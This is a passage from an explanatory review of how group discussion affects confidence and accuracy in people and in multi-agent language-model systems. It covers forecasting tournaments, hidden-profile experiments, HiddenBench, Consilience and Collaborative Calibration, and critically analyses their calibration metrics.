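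Both theories are about opinions, and people can become more extreme in an opinion without becoming more certain of it. Someone who moves from +1 to +2 on de Gaulle may already have been certain of the +1. Still, the theories imply different things about confidence. If new arguments move people, confidence should rise where the arguments mostly favor one side and fall where members hear good objections. Discussion would then improve discrimination as long as the better arguments tend to favor the right answer. Confidence should barely change in a group whose members all know the same arguments, unless they mistake repetition for new support.

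If people adjust their confidence by comparing their answers with those of others, it should depend on how many others agree and how sure they seem, even if nobody gives a reason. Confidence would then rise about as much when the group shares a misconception as when it is right. An experimenter could separate the effect of comparison from the effect of hearing reasons by letting some groups see only one another's answers and others discuss their reasons as well.

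### Following the most confident member

*Wise teamwork* (Silver, Mellers and Tetlock, 2021) examined 969 discussions in two laboratory studies. Working without their phones, participants estimated quantities such as the diameter of Neptune or the population of Madagascar and stated how confident they were. They then talked in small groups for two or three minutes and entered new estimates, which didn't have to agree. The researchers compared each group's average estimate before and after the discussion, so a discussion counted as a success only if it beat plain averaging. Discussion improved the estimates on some questions, made no difference on others, and made them much worse on others.

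A quantity that the researchers call collective confidence calibration predicted improvement over and above how much the group knew to begin with. It is high when the members with better initial estimates are also more confident, and low when the reverse is true. Despite its name, it is a form of discrimination, measured between the members of a group. Barbara Mellers stressed in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton that average confidence plays no part in it.

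On a hard question, people can't easily tell who knows the answer, so they follow whoever seems surest. Neptune's diameter is about 49,000 km. Suppose three people guess 50,000, 80,000 and 110,000 km, for an average of 80,000. If the person who guessed 50,000 is the most confident and the other two move halfway toward that guess, the average drops to 65,000. If the person who guessed 110,000 is the most confident, it rises to 95,000. The confidence-weighted debates in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* also depend on the more confident participants being more accurate.

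The evidence for this in people is correlational. Silver and colleagues relied on existing differences between groups, so well-calibrated groups might have had other advantages too. But a second measure supports the explanation, since discussions also tended to help when members could correctly pick out the most knowledgeable person among them.

Rising confidence was a poor sign that discussion had made a group more accurate. Ike Silver said in the interview that confidence rose in about 90% of groups, while accuracy improved in only 55 to 60%, so at least about 30% of groups became more confident without becoming more accurate. Participants expected the discussion to help, and afterwards they believed it had. These percentages don't show whether confidence rose more in the groups that improved. If it did, discussion could have inflated confidence overall and still made it more informative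 about accuracy.

Following confident people is often sensible. Koriat (2015) notes that on many two-choice tasks, people are more confident when they are right, and the correlation between confidence and accuracy within a person is typically moderate to high. In *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021) found that real groups weigh their members' confidence much as a confidence-weighted vote does. Such a vote is the theoretically optimal way to combine answers if confidence is accurate and errors are independent.

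Confidence can also rise when accuracy stays low. *Confidence in Dyadic Decision Making* (2015) compared pairs of unconfident people, pairs of confident people and mixed pairs on the same kind of test. The unconfident pairs gained the most confidence, the mixed pairs gained some and the confident pairs gained none. Every type of pair was right about 55% of the time. The confident pairs may have had little room to rise, like language models that begin a debate at 99% confidence.

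The extra confidence can reduce accuracy. The Association for Psychological Science's *Collaboration Can Breed Overconfidence* describes work by Julia Minson in which pairs began slightly more accurate than individuals but lost this advantage when everyone could revise their answers. The pairs resisted outside input and would have been significantly more accurate if they had accepted it.

Some evidence suggests that discussion can teach people how much they know. In *Group Discussions Improve Competence Calibration*, people who had first discussed unrelated estimation problems became better at judging their own competence on later ones. Weighting estimates by self-rated competence did worse than a simple average when people lacked that experience, but the weighted estimates improved considerably when they had it. A poster by Langer (2022) shows that part of this result rests on few groups.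 Of 64 groups that exchanged no information, 9 counted as poorly calibrated and 2 as well calibrated. After two rounds of exchange, 3 of another 64 groups were poorly calibrated and 6 were well calibrated. After four rounds, none of 16 groups were poorly calibrated and 2 were well calibrated. The trend is toward better calibration, but most groups fell into neither category.

### Forecasting teams

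The best evidence in favor of discussion comes from a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Thousands of volunteers forecast geopolitical events, and the winning research group, the Good Judgment Project, ran randomized experiments on its own forecasters. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar et al., 2014) covers the first two years, with 199 questions that stayed open for about three months on average.

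In the first year, some forecasters worked alone, and others worked alone but saw the distribution of everyone's forecasts. A third group worked in online teams of up to 25 people, who could share news articles, explain their forecasts and criticize one another's reasoning. Comparing these groups comes close to separating the effect of seeing other people's forecasts from the effect of discussing the reasons for them. Forecasters who saw the distribution did better than those who worked entirely alone, and teams did better than both.

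Among forecasters with no training in probability or scenarios, the average Brier score in a question's last week was 0.31 for those working alone, 0.30 for those who saw the crowd's forecasts and 0.22 for team members. These scores add up the errors on every outcome, so they run from 0 to 2 and are twice the size of ordinary Brier scores for a yes-or-no question. Teams had advantages besides hearing reasons, including guidance on working together and the chance to encourage one another. They also revised their forecasts slightly more often, but they still scored better after the researchers adjusted for this.

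Splitting the scores into calibration and resolution shows that teams had better resolution in both years, which a uniform change in confidence could not produce. Teams were also better calibrated in the second year, but for the first year the researchers report a calibration gain only from training.

Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, added a third year, for a total of 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people. They took the probability of the outcome that a forecaster thought most likely as that forecaster's confidence, and checked how often this outcome occurred:

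| Condition | Mean confidence | Right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Teams were about 2 points more accurate than individuals and less than 1 point more confident. Training worked mostly by lowering confidence. The difference in overconfidence between teams and individuals wasn't statistically significant, with or without training, so these figures are better evidence that teamwork improves accuracy than that it reduces overconfidence. They do show that a group's confidence can rise without rising more than its accuracy. Forecasters in every condition were still overconfident at the very top of the scale, and forecasts made with complete certainty came true only 84% of the time.

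The tournament researchers scored forecasters one by one, while Silver and colleagues, in the Wharton laboratory, scored the average of a group. Suppose two people guess 0 and 100 for a quantity that is really 50. Their average is exactly right. If they talk and both settle on 60, each is far more accurate, but their average is worse. Team members can therefore outperform lone forecasters even where averaging the lone forecasters' guesses would have worked better than discussion.

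In the second year, the researchers put the top 2% of forecasters into teams of 12. These "superforecasters" had a last-week Brier score of 0.07, against 0.16 for ordinary teams, and better calibration and resolution. It is hard to say how much of this came from discussion, because the superforecasters were selected for skill and made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for ordinary team members.

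Teams could also be confidently wrong. In September 2011, the tournament's organizers asked whether a lethal confrontation involving government forces would occur in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20% and lowered their estimates as months passed without one. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

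### Structured procedures

Researchers have also tried to improve discussion by controlling who says what and when. Janet Sniezek compared four procedures in *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting* (1989). As Collins recounts the experiment in *Improving deliberation*, groups of five used 14 months of data to forecast the next month's sales at a campus store. A "dictator" group discussed who its best member was and submitted that person's estimate. A consensus group talked until its members agreed. A dialectic group considered why its average estimate might be too high or too low. A Delphi group exchanged anonymous estimates over several rounds without meeting.

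Every procedure beat the average of the members' initial estimates. The dictator groups reduced the error by 7.5%, Delphi by 2.3%, the dialectic procedure by 1.3% and consensus by 0.8%. Using the initial estimates of the most accurate members would have reduced it by 11.6%. Discussion helped the dictator groups choose well, but it then tended to move the chosen members' forecasts toward the group's average, which raised their error by 8.5%.

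The relationship between confidence and accuracy depended on the procedure. A different experiment by Sniezek and Rebecca Henry measured confidence by the range of values people thought likely. Groups gave narrower ranges than individuals, as Collins explains in *Group deliberation*, and 98% of participants ranked their own group's judgments in the top half.

In a review cited by Collins, Delphi was more accurate than simple averaging in 12 of 14 studies. Its advantage over ordinary meetings is less certain. Graefe's *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets* reports no significant overall difference in accuracy among the four methods in experiments with 227 participants and ten factual questions. Delphi did better than meetings on two questions and equally well on eight. But the task didn't involve knowledge spread among the members, so they had little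 to pool in discussion.

Averaging answers from small groups can also be useful. Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* describes an experiment with a live crowd in which groups of five discussed questions for a minute each. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of 1,400 individual answers. Part of the benefit may come from how groups reason. Navajas and co-authors analyzed more than 1,000 online discussions and found that groups that broke an estimation problem into parts and used those to work out an approximate answer made smaller errors.

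### Conditions for a useful discussion

The Wharton discussions lasted a few minutes, and participants had no phones or other way to look anything up. Tournament teams had months, the whole internet, and regular scores on their performance. Because the settings differ in several ways, comparing them can't show which difference produced the better results in the tournament. The experiments within each setting are more informative, and several of them suggest that results depend on what members bring to the discussion.

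Discussion helps more when the members who know more are also more confident, because the others will follow confidence anyway. It also helps more when members have different things to contribute. Opposed camps moved toward each other when each could offer arguments the other hadn't heard, whereas like-minded groups in Colorado became more extreme. Facts that only some members know can improve a decision in the same way, if those members mention them. Recording initial answers before anyone speaks preserves independent judgments that the group can still average if the discussion goes badly.

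The groups in the 1970 experiment polarized, and the Wharton groups became overconfident, even though neither had to reach consensus. As a remedy, Mellers and Silver have suggested simple instructions, such as asking members to think of at least one reason their answer could be wrong, and to change an estimate only if they trust the reasons for the change. At the time of the interview, they were still testing whether these instructions would help.

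### Repeating the 1969 experiment with language models

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, adapted Moscovici and Zavalloni's design to groups of language-model agents. Four agents started with ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on the scale from −3 to +3, so the group leaned positive. They discussed a question until they agreed, and then each gave a final rating. All four agents in a group ran on the same model, and the experiment used three models.

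The groups did not polarize. Across 24 runs, the average rating moved by −0.09, slightly toward the middle of the scale. Treating the runs as independent gives a 95% interval of about −0.33 to +0.15, which excludes the shifts of 0.28 and 0.48 that the French students showed in the direction they leaned. The final average was between 1 and 2 in 21 of the 24 runs, as one would expect if the agents had compromised.

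Liu and colleagues then added single sentences to the agents' instructions to see whether any would produce polarization. Telling agents that they would rather say what they really thought than take a middle position made the discussions two and a half times as long, but the ratings stayed near the middle. A sentence that made agents more open to unfamiliar arguments moved the average 0.19 points toward the extreme, too little to establish an effect. Only the sentence encouraging conformity had a clear effect, moving the ratings 0.23 points toward the middle.

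Persuasive-arguments theory may explain this. Students bring their own arguments to a discussion, but these agents got their starting ratings from the experimenters and shared one model's knowledge, so they may have had few new arguments to offer one another. The result may not carry over to groups of different models or to agents that form their own opinions.

Compromise would also remove differences in confidence that might have shown who knew the answer. If agents with 95%, 70% and 60% confidence in the same answer all settle on 75%, those differences disappear even though the average stays the same.

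The debates that He and colleagues scored showed no significant polarization either, although models reasoning alone usually polarized. In the human experiments, people shifted after discussing the question but not after answering it twice on their own.

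## Hidden profiles and evidence split among members

Discussion can achieve more when members know different things, unlike the agents in the repeat of the French experiment. A group may have all the facts it needs while each member's own facts point to the wrong answer, which psychologists call a hidden profile. This is a hard test for confidence because members who weigh the evidence correctly must come to prefer an answer that few or none of them preferred at the start.

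### An election with split information

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, had 228 students choose a student body president from three invented candidates. Each candidate's profile contained 16 facts. Candidate A had eight good, four neutral and four bad facts, while B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad. A separate sample had rated the facts beforehand, so A was the best candidate only by the standards of people like the participants.

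In some groups of four, everyone read the full profiles, while in others each member read only part of them. One version gave each member all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, with a different pair for each person. For B, each member read all four good points and one bad one. Together, the four still had every fact, and they were warned in the instructions that others might know things they didn't.

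Of the 18 groups with full profiles, 83% chose A, the best candidate, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with split information. Discussion strengthened a group's initial leaning by a similar amount whether it favored A or B, an inferior candidate. Support for A rose from 67% to 85% among fully informed students, and support for B rose from 61% to 75% among those whose facts favored B.

In another version, half of each group read facts favoring B and half read facts favoring C. Stasser and Titus had expected this disagreement to help by prompting a closer look at the evidence, but these groups chose A no more often than the others. All seven of the split-information groups that chose A happened to include at least two people who had favored A before the discussion.

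Simple probability explains part of the failure. In a group of four, if each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact they all know will come up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact only one of them knows. People also tend to mention facts that support their current preference. Memory tests are consistent with this explanation. After discussion, members of split-information groups remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had already read, but not significantly more of the bad points that others could have told them.

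Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 hidden-profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. Groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when everyone had all the facts, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Larger groups talked longer and spent a greater share of the discussion on facts everyone already knew.

The time groups spend discussing facts that all members already know is largely wasted. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), three-person groups decided which of two professors had received a teaching award nomination. They talked more about shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch), a meta-analysis of 72 studies, also links information sharing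 to better performance.

People, however, may choose wrongly even after hearing all the facts. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave participants individual information about a personnel decision, then a transcript in which a group exchanged every relevant fact. Most of those whose initial information was misleading still failed to choose the best candidate, because they judged the new facts in light of the preference they had already formed.

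### What confidence should do

Suppose three agents must choose between answers A and B, starting from even odds. All three have seen the same clue, which is three times as likely if A is right as if B is right. Each also has a private clue that is twice as likely if B is right as if A is right, and the clues are independent. Each agent's odds for A are 3 × ½ = 1.5 to 1, so each gives A a 60% chance.

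Pooling the evidence means counting every clue once. The odds for A are then 3 × ½ × ½ × ½ = 0.375 to 1, which gives A a 27% chance and B a 73% chance, so all three agents should switch from A to B.

If they exchange only their opinions and multiply the odds as if those opinions were independent, they get 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375 to 1, or 77% for A. This correctly counts each private clue once, but it counts the shared clue three times. Dividing by 3 × 3 = 9 removes the two extra copies and brings the odds back to 0.375 to 1. An agent could make this correction if it knew what the others had seen, which the opinions alone don't reveal.

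Uniform hedging can't fix the problem either, because it can lower 60% confidence in A to 55% or 51%, but never below 50%. If B is right, the Brier score for the probability of A is 0.36 at 60% and 0.25 at 50%. Pooling the clues lowers the score to 0.07, while double counting raises it to 0.60.

The table shows each agent's probability for A as the agents announce their private clues one at a time:

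| Clues announced so far | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Agent 1's | 60% | 43% | 43% |
| Agent 1's and agent 2's | 43% | 43% | 27% |
| All three | 27% | 27% | 27% |

The agents' average confidence in their current answers hides the switch. It slips from 60% to 58%, then climbs to 62% and 73%.

The same three opinions can also justify a probability for A of 77% if they come from independent evidence, 60% if they all rest on one clue, or 27% with the hidden profile. Because the confidence scores are the same in all three cases, agents have to exchange evidence to tell them apart. The error grows with more agents. Five agents with clues of the same kind would still each say 60%, but the pooled probability of A would be 9%, while double-counting the shared evidence would give 88%.

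Agreement justifies higher confidence to the extent that it comes from separate evidence. Meyen and colleagues showed each of three students a different sequence of red and blue disks, all generated by the same simulated coin, and asked them to decide whether the coin was fair or biased. In one scenario, the three sequences supported the same answer with ideal confidences of 87%, 70% and 62%, which together justify 96%. The seven groups tended to state less confidence than their members' own ratings implied. With its average settings, the model fitted to their behavior would lower 96% to about 83%.

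People can also give too much weight to repeated evidence. Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, played individual listeners a recording about four applicants for a shared flat. One applicant had three good points and three bad ones, and a better one had six good points and two bad ones. Without repetition, listeners rated the weaker applicant 46 out of 100 and the better one 60. When the recording repeated the weaker applicant's good points and the better applicant's bad ones, the ratings became 56 and 55. Explicitly warning listeners to disregard repetitions didn't help, as those who were warned gave ratings of 60 and 55.

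A discussion among language models can easily produce the same kind of repetition. Several agents may restate a fact that was in all of their prompts, and copies of one model may repeat one another's errors even when their prompts differ.

### HiddenBench

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for language models. In one task, four village leaders must decide where to evacuate. They all know that West City has well-supplied hotels and is across a bridge, that East Town offers shelter and is beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One leader also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the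 tunnel, and the fourth that a massive fire is blocking the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving North Hill, which still has a driveway.

This is harder than the example with three clues. The river level means little without the news about the dam, so a leader may not realize it is worth mentioning.

Formally, a task has *N* agents and a set of options, of which exactly one, *o*\*, is correct. Agent *i* receives the shared facts and its own private ones, which together form its information *I*ᵢ. It makes a first decision *d*ᵢ from *I*ᵢ alone, and the agents then exchange messages *M*. The condition for a hidden profile is

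*d*ᵢ ≠ *o*\* for at least one agent *i*, and *f*′(*I*₁ ∪ … ∪ *I*ₙ, *M*) = *o*\*

where *f*′ is the decision an agent makes after communication. In words, somebody starts out wrong, but the combined facts lead to the right answer. The accompanying description is stricter than the formula and requires that no agent's own information be enough to find the answer.

To enforce the condition, the researchers filtered 200 candidate tasks written by GPT-4.1. They kept the 57 on which GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when given only their own facts. They completed the set with three handmade tasks and five from human studies.

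The agents take turns writing one or two sentences and then vote. Nobody tells them that their information differs. Li and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, with ten sessions per task, and measured accuracy as the share of agents that voted for the right option. They also ran three of the tasks with 96 people, who chatted online in groups of four for 15 minutes. Each person earned a dollar for a correct answer and another dollar if everyone in their group was correct.

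| Group | Own facts, before discussion | After discussion | All facts, no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, three tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1, same three tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65 tasks | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% |
| All 15 models, 65 tasks | 8.2% to 21.7% | 30.1% on average | 80.7% on average |

GPT-4.1 did better than people when it had all the facts, but worse when it had to get them through discussion. Discussion closed 54% of the performance gap between having private and full information for the human groups, and 31% for GPT-4.1. Among the 15 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most from discussion and GPT-5-Nano gained nothing. Models that reasoned well alone didn't reliably do well in groups.

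On the three tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 11% after five rounds of discussion to 23% after fifteen, then fell to 13% after twenty. Instructing the agents to share all information raised accuracy to 47%. Accuracy generally fell as groups grew, from 51% with three agents to 2% with seven. This trend is rough because the tasks differed between group sizes and most sizes had only five tasks.

Li and colleagues then tested whether agents failed to share facts or to combine them. When they forced every agent to begin by disclosing everything it knew, accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 4% to 93% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 98% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The starting figures are oddly low, since Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55% on the full benchmark, so the size of the improvement may be misleading. But accuracy above 90% leaves little doubt that these models can combine facts once they have them.

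Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's participants could not do this reliably, even with every fact in front of them, possibly because they were committed to their first choice. The models may have been less committed to theirs, since the printed prompt for the final vote shows an agent the discussion without reminding it how it voted before.

A less drastic procedure also worked well. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarized the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and voted. Accuracy on the 18 tasks was between 73% and 80% for the three models tested.

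Instructing one agent in a group of four to disagree raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%. In human groups, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) found that dissent improved decisions, mainly by making discussion more intense. Their participants disagreed because they preferred different options, whereas the adversarial agents were following a prompt and may have had no relevant facts to add.

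### Consilience

In *Consilience* (August 2026), Babu, Kaur and colleagues present a method for steering such discussions. At each turn, a controller chooses the kind of message the group needs, and a fixed rule then chooses which agent writes it. The controller can request a challenge to the leading answer, an explanation from an agent that disagrees, a new fact, or a contribution from an agent that has said little. Some versions can also end the discussion and call a vote.

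After each message, every agent gives a probability for each option. The system averages these probabilities and calculates how uncertain the average is and how much the agents disagree. It also estimates whether the latest message was repetitive and whether it added new evidence, and measures the length of the transcript. It adds a penalty if the group is more than 70% sure early on without much new evidence. The controller tries to reduce a loss, which is a weighted sum of these six quantities.

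The word "calibrated" in the method's full title comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past errors to set a limit for future ones. The error here is regret, which is the loss after the controller's proposed action minus the loss after the best available action. Suppose 19 earlier discussions reached the third turn, and the desired reliability is 90%. The limit is the 18th smallest of their 19 regrets, since (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If the new discussion is like the earlier ones, its regret at that turn will be within the limit with at least 90% probability. When the regret of a proposed action exceeds the limit, the system replaces that action with the one that has the lowest regret.

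This guarantee concerns the choice of the next message at each turn. It doesn't make the agents' confidence match their accuracy, and Babu and colleagues state that it doesn't ensure a correct answer either. Its practical value is also unclear, because calculating regret requires trying every action first, and a system that has done this could take the best one.

The accuracy results are nonetheless strong. Across 12 models on HiddenBench, the best controller, a set of fixed rules, averaged 83%. Ordinary turn-taking averaged 26%, and agents that had all the facts but didn't discuss them averaged 70%. Newer models still have trouble with unguided discussion. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 2026 model, reached only 43% with turn-taking, compared with 95% with all the facts and 100% with the rules.

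Conformal prediction probably contributed little to this, since the same rules averaged 82% on the same models without it. The two sets of results may not cover identical tasks, because the percentages with conformal prediction are consistent with 45 tasks and those without it with 65. Choosing which agent to ask, and what to ask it for, mattered more. Accuracy fell by an average of 4.6 points when the researchers stopped the controllers from calling on quiet agents, and by 3.8 points when they removed requests for new evidence.

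Part of the gain may also come from the prompts. Consilience labels each agent's private facts as visible only to that agent and tells it to share relevant evidence. HiddenBench deliberately leaves agents unaware that some of their facts are private. If the turn-taking baseline used HiddenBench's original prompts, as its description suggests, some of the benefit of these labels is attributed to the controller.

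Discussion may also help agents use facts better than if they had simply been given them all at the start. On a second set of tasks, about group travel, agents averaged 67% with the best controller, 50% with turn-taking and only 37% with full information but no discussion. But agents in a discussion write a good deal before they vote, so some of this advantage could come from the extra reasoning.

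### Confidence when the first impression is wrong

Neither study measured whether discussion improved calibration. HiddenBench agents return a vote and a written reason, but no probability. Consilience collects probabilities throughout and uses the final confidence ratings to break ties, but it evaluates only the accuracy of the votes.

Consilience might inflate its probabilities, so they would be worth scoring. Its loss falls as the group becomes more certain, whichever answer the group favors. In the example with three agents, the uncertainty term alone would give a lower loss for the double-counted 77% for A than for the correct 73% for B. The terms for repetition and new evidence should counteract this, but nobody has reported whether they do so enough to keep confidence accurate.

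Babu and colleagues trained versions of a controller for Qwen3-8B on different parts of the available information. The version that used only the agents' uncertainty and disagreement succeeded on 75.6% of 45 tasks, compared with 82.2% for the version that used only repetition, new evidence and premature consensus. This suggests, only indirectly, that signs that agents were sharing facts may be a better guide to the state of a discussion than the agents' confidence, but the difference is just three tasks.

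It is not known whether agents' probabilities cross 50% at the right moment as private facts emerge, or whether agents grow surer of a wrong answer when others repeat the shared facts. Neither study has shown whether groups that found all the facts end up more confident than groups that missed some. If they do, a user could use the final confidence to judge when to trust a group's answer.

HiddenBench could answer some of these questions if its agents also reported probabilities, but its tasks are unsuitable for judging calibration before discussion. Every task gives a misleading first impression, so even sensible initial confidence will look far too high, and lowering confidence on every question will look like an improvement. In the example with three agents, all the private clues would contradict the shared one on only about 10% of questions if clues appeared at their natural rates. An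 agent whose two clues conflict would be right 60% of the time across all questions, matching its stated confidence, but only 27% of the time on that 10% of questions.

A fair test would therefore mix hidden profiles with questions on which the shared evidence favors the correct answer. It could use clues of known strength, like the disks in the coin experiment, so that the correct probability is known after every message. One forecasting study split information among language-model agents and scored the probabilities they gave to real events, but the correct probabilities for those events are unknown.

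## Collaborative Calibration, a 2024 method that reports better calibration

The hidden-profile studies evaluated only the agents' votes. Two years earlier, Yang and colleagues had presented Collaborative Calibration, a discussion procedure meant mainly to improve the calibration of models' confidence. Research on human teams by Silver and colleagues inspired the method. It used GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and a Cohere model, all from 2022 and 2023, so its results are dated, but later researchers have borrowed the design.

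### Experts first, then a debate

The procedure starts with four kinds of expert agent. One reasons step by step, one writes a program, one breaks the question into smaller questions and searches for the answers, and one writes down background knowledge before answering.

The method needs questions with known answers to choose the experts, although Yang and colleagues call it training-free. Each candidate answers some of these questions and states its confidence. Its score is the average of these confidences, counted as positive for right answers, negative for wrong ones, and zero when it abstains. Candidates below 0.2 drop out, and the others share six places, with higher-scoring candidates getting more.

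This "calibration score" can favor overconfidence. An agent that is right 60% of the time scores 0.12 if it always states 60% confidence, and 0.18 if it always states 90%. In the experiments, the experts selected for arithmetic used step-by-step reasoning and programming, while those selected for everything else used step-by-step reasoning and background knowledge. The search experts were never selected.

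The six experts answer independently. GPT-3.5 and the Cohere model give their confidence in text, while Mistral's comes from its token probabilities. GPT-3.5 then groups answers that mean the same thing into "stances", each with a vote count and an average confidence.

In the second stage, six new agents, all running on GPT-3.5, debate the stances. One of the questions asks which element was discovered in 1898 and named after the Greek word for "new". If four experts had answered neon and two xenon, four of the new agents would defend neon and two xenon. The debate then has four steps:

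1. Each agent writes up to three sentences in support of its assigned stance.
2. Other agents rate the argument for consistency, clarity and conciseness. They also list its premises, and a search agent checks any that the model is unsure about.
3. Each agent reads one argument for its stance and one against it, along with the ratings and the number of agents on each side. It then votes for any answer it likes and explains whether its confidence should change.
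4. In a separate call, the agent reads its own explanation and gives a final confidence.

The majority determines the group's answer, and the average of the final scores is its confidence.

The last prompt includes the agent's "original confidence", but the agent never chose its original answer. If it has since switched answers, the number refers to its old answer, and anchoring on the number would carry confidence in that answer over to the new one.

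The vote counts could matter more than the arguments. Yang and colleagues print four sample explanations, and all four appeal to the group's consensus or majority. The procedure assigns stances in proportion to the experts' votes, so the stances effectively show each agent how the experts voted. That could make the agent's confidence more informative even if the arguments had no effect.

### Results on six tasks

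Yang and colleagues used 300 questions for each task except business ethics, which had fewer. Their closest baseline takes six answers from GPT-3.5 and combines stated confidence with how much the answers agree. The last column of the table shows the lowest ECE among the other methods they compared.

| Task | ECE, baseline | ECE, Collaborative Calibration | Brier, baseline | Brier, Collaborative Calibration | ECE, best other method |
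|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.657 | 0.086 | 0.620 | 0.213 | 0.093 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.055 | 0.070 | 0.050 | 0.062 | 0.054 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0.094 | 0.129 | 0.065 |
| AmbigQA (ambiguous questions) | 0.052 | 0.026 | 0.098 | 0.126 | 0.134 |
| Date Understanding | 0.092 | 0.055 | 0.162 | 0.130 | 0.146 |
| Business Ethics | 0.141 | 0.132 | 0.201 | 0.203 | 0.124 |

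Collaborative Calibration had the lowest ECE on four of the six tasks. Its Brier score was clearly better than the baseline's on two tasks, clearly worse on three, and nearly the same on business ethics.

Some figures for the other methods come from earlier papers. One method's trivia and science results match those in *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), which used samples of 1,000 questions and calculated Brier scores after temperature scaling. Those Brier scores aren't comparable with the rest, so the six-answer baseline is the fairer comparison.

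The paper defines ECE with squared gaps between confidence and accuracy, but its reported values must have been computed with unsquared gaps. With squared gaps, ECE could never exceed the Brier score, yet the reported ECE exceeds it three times, most clearly for the baseline on GSM8K.

The baseline's ECE of 0.657 is also the main reason the method looks so strong on mathematics. If that error comes from overconfidence, the baseline can't have answered more than about 34% of the questions correctly. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) reports a nearly identical ECE of 0.660 for GPT-3.5 with a plain prompt, and 0.101 when the model reasoned step by step. Most of the improvement on GSM8K could therefore come from working through the problem before answering. When confidence was measured by agreement among five step-by-step answers, without any discussion, AUROC was 0.927 and ECE was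 0.063, lower than Collaborative Calibration's 0.086.

In the same paper, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning gave every answer 100% confidence, yet its ECE was only 0.064 because it got 93.6% of the questions right.

### Lower ECE with a worse Brier score

ECE fell on both datasets, but the Brier score rose by 0.035 on SciQ and 0.028 on AmbigQA. The increase must come from lower accuracy, less resolution, or both, because poorer calibration can't account for it. If the gaps between confidence and accuracy were similar in every bin, the reliability term would be about 0.001 for Collaborative Calibration and 0.003 for the baseline, a slight improvement.

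A small drop in accuracy would be enough to explain the whole increase on SciQ. If the share of right answers fell from 90% to 85%, the uncertainty term would rise by slightly more than that increase, from 0.090 to 0.128. Such a drop is plausible because Mistral and the Cohere model, which supplied four of the six initial answers, were less accurate than GPT-3.5.

Yang and colleagues write that their method doesn't reduce accuracy, but they don't report each method's accuracy. If they are right about these two tasks, and most answers were correct, resolution must have fallen. Accuracy and AUROC figures would have shown which explanation is correct.

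The paper's appendix shows that Collaborative Calibration produced more varied confidence scores than the baseline on SciQ, GSM8K and Date Understanding. On SciQ, the more varied scores evidently didn't lead to a better Brier score.

The results are also ambiguous on the tasks where both measures improved. On Date Understanding, the Brier score fell by 0.032, but an increase in accuracy from 80% to 84% would explain 0.026 of that even if confidence were no more useful for identifying errors.

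Chance may also affect the smaller differences in ECE. With 300 questions, even perfectly calibrated scores would have an average ECE of nearly 0.06 if spread evenly over ten bins. The table has no error bars, so the fall from 0.052 to 0.026 on AmbigQA is weak evidence of better calibration.

### What the comparison leaves unseparated

Collaborative Calibration differs from the baseline in almost every respect. It adds two other models, specialized prompts, programs, selection on labeled questions, search-based fact checks, assigned arguments, vote counts, a second vote and a new request for confidence. If each argument gets two ratings and each step takes one call, six agents need about 36 calls per question, not counting grouping or searching, while the baseline needs six.

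The only ablation in the appendix compares confidence before and after the second stage on TriviaQA. Yang and colleagues report that both ECE and the Brier score fell significantly. This is the best evidence that something in this stage helped, but TriviaQA is also the task on which the full method did clearly worse than the baseline on both measures. If the ablation used the same questions, the experts' confidence must have scored even worse before the debate, and the second stage only partly corrected it.

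This ablation doesn't isolate the effect of discussion either. The first-stage scores come from three models, some as token probabilities and some as stated numbers, while the second-stage scores all come from GPT-3.5 in one format. Asking GPT-3.5 to rate the experts' answers, without any discussion, might have produced some of the improvement.

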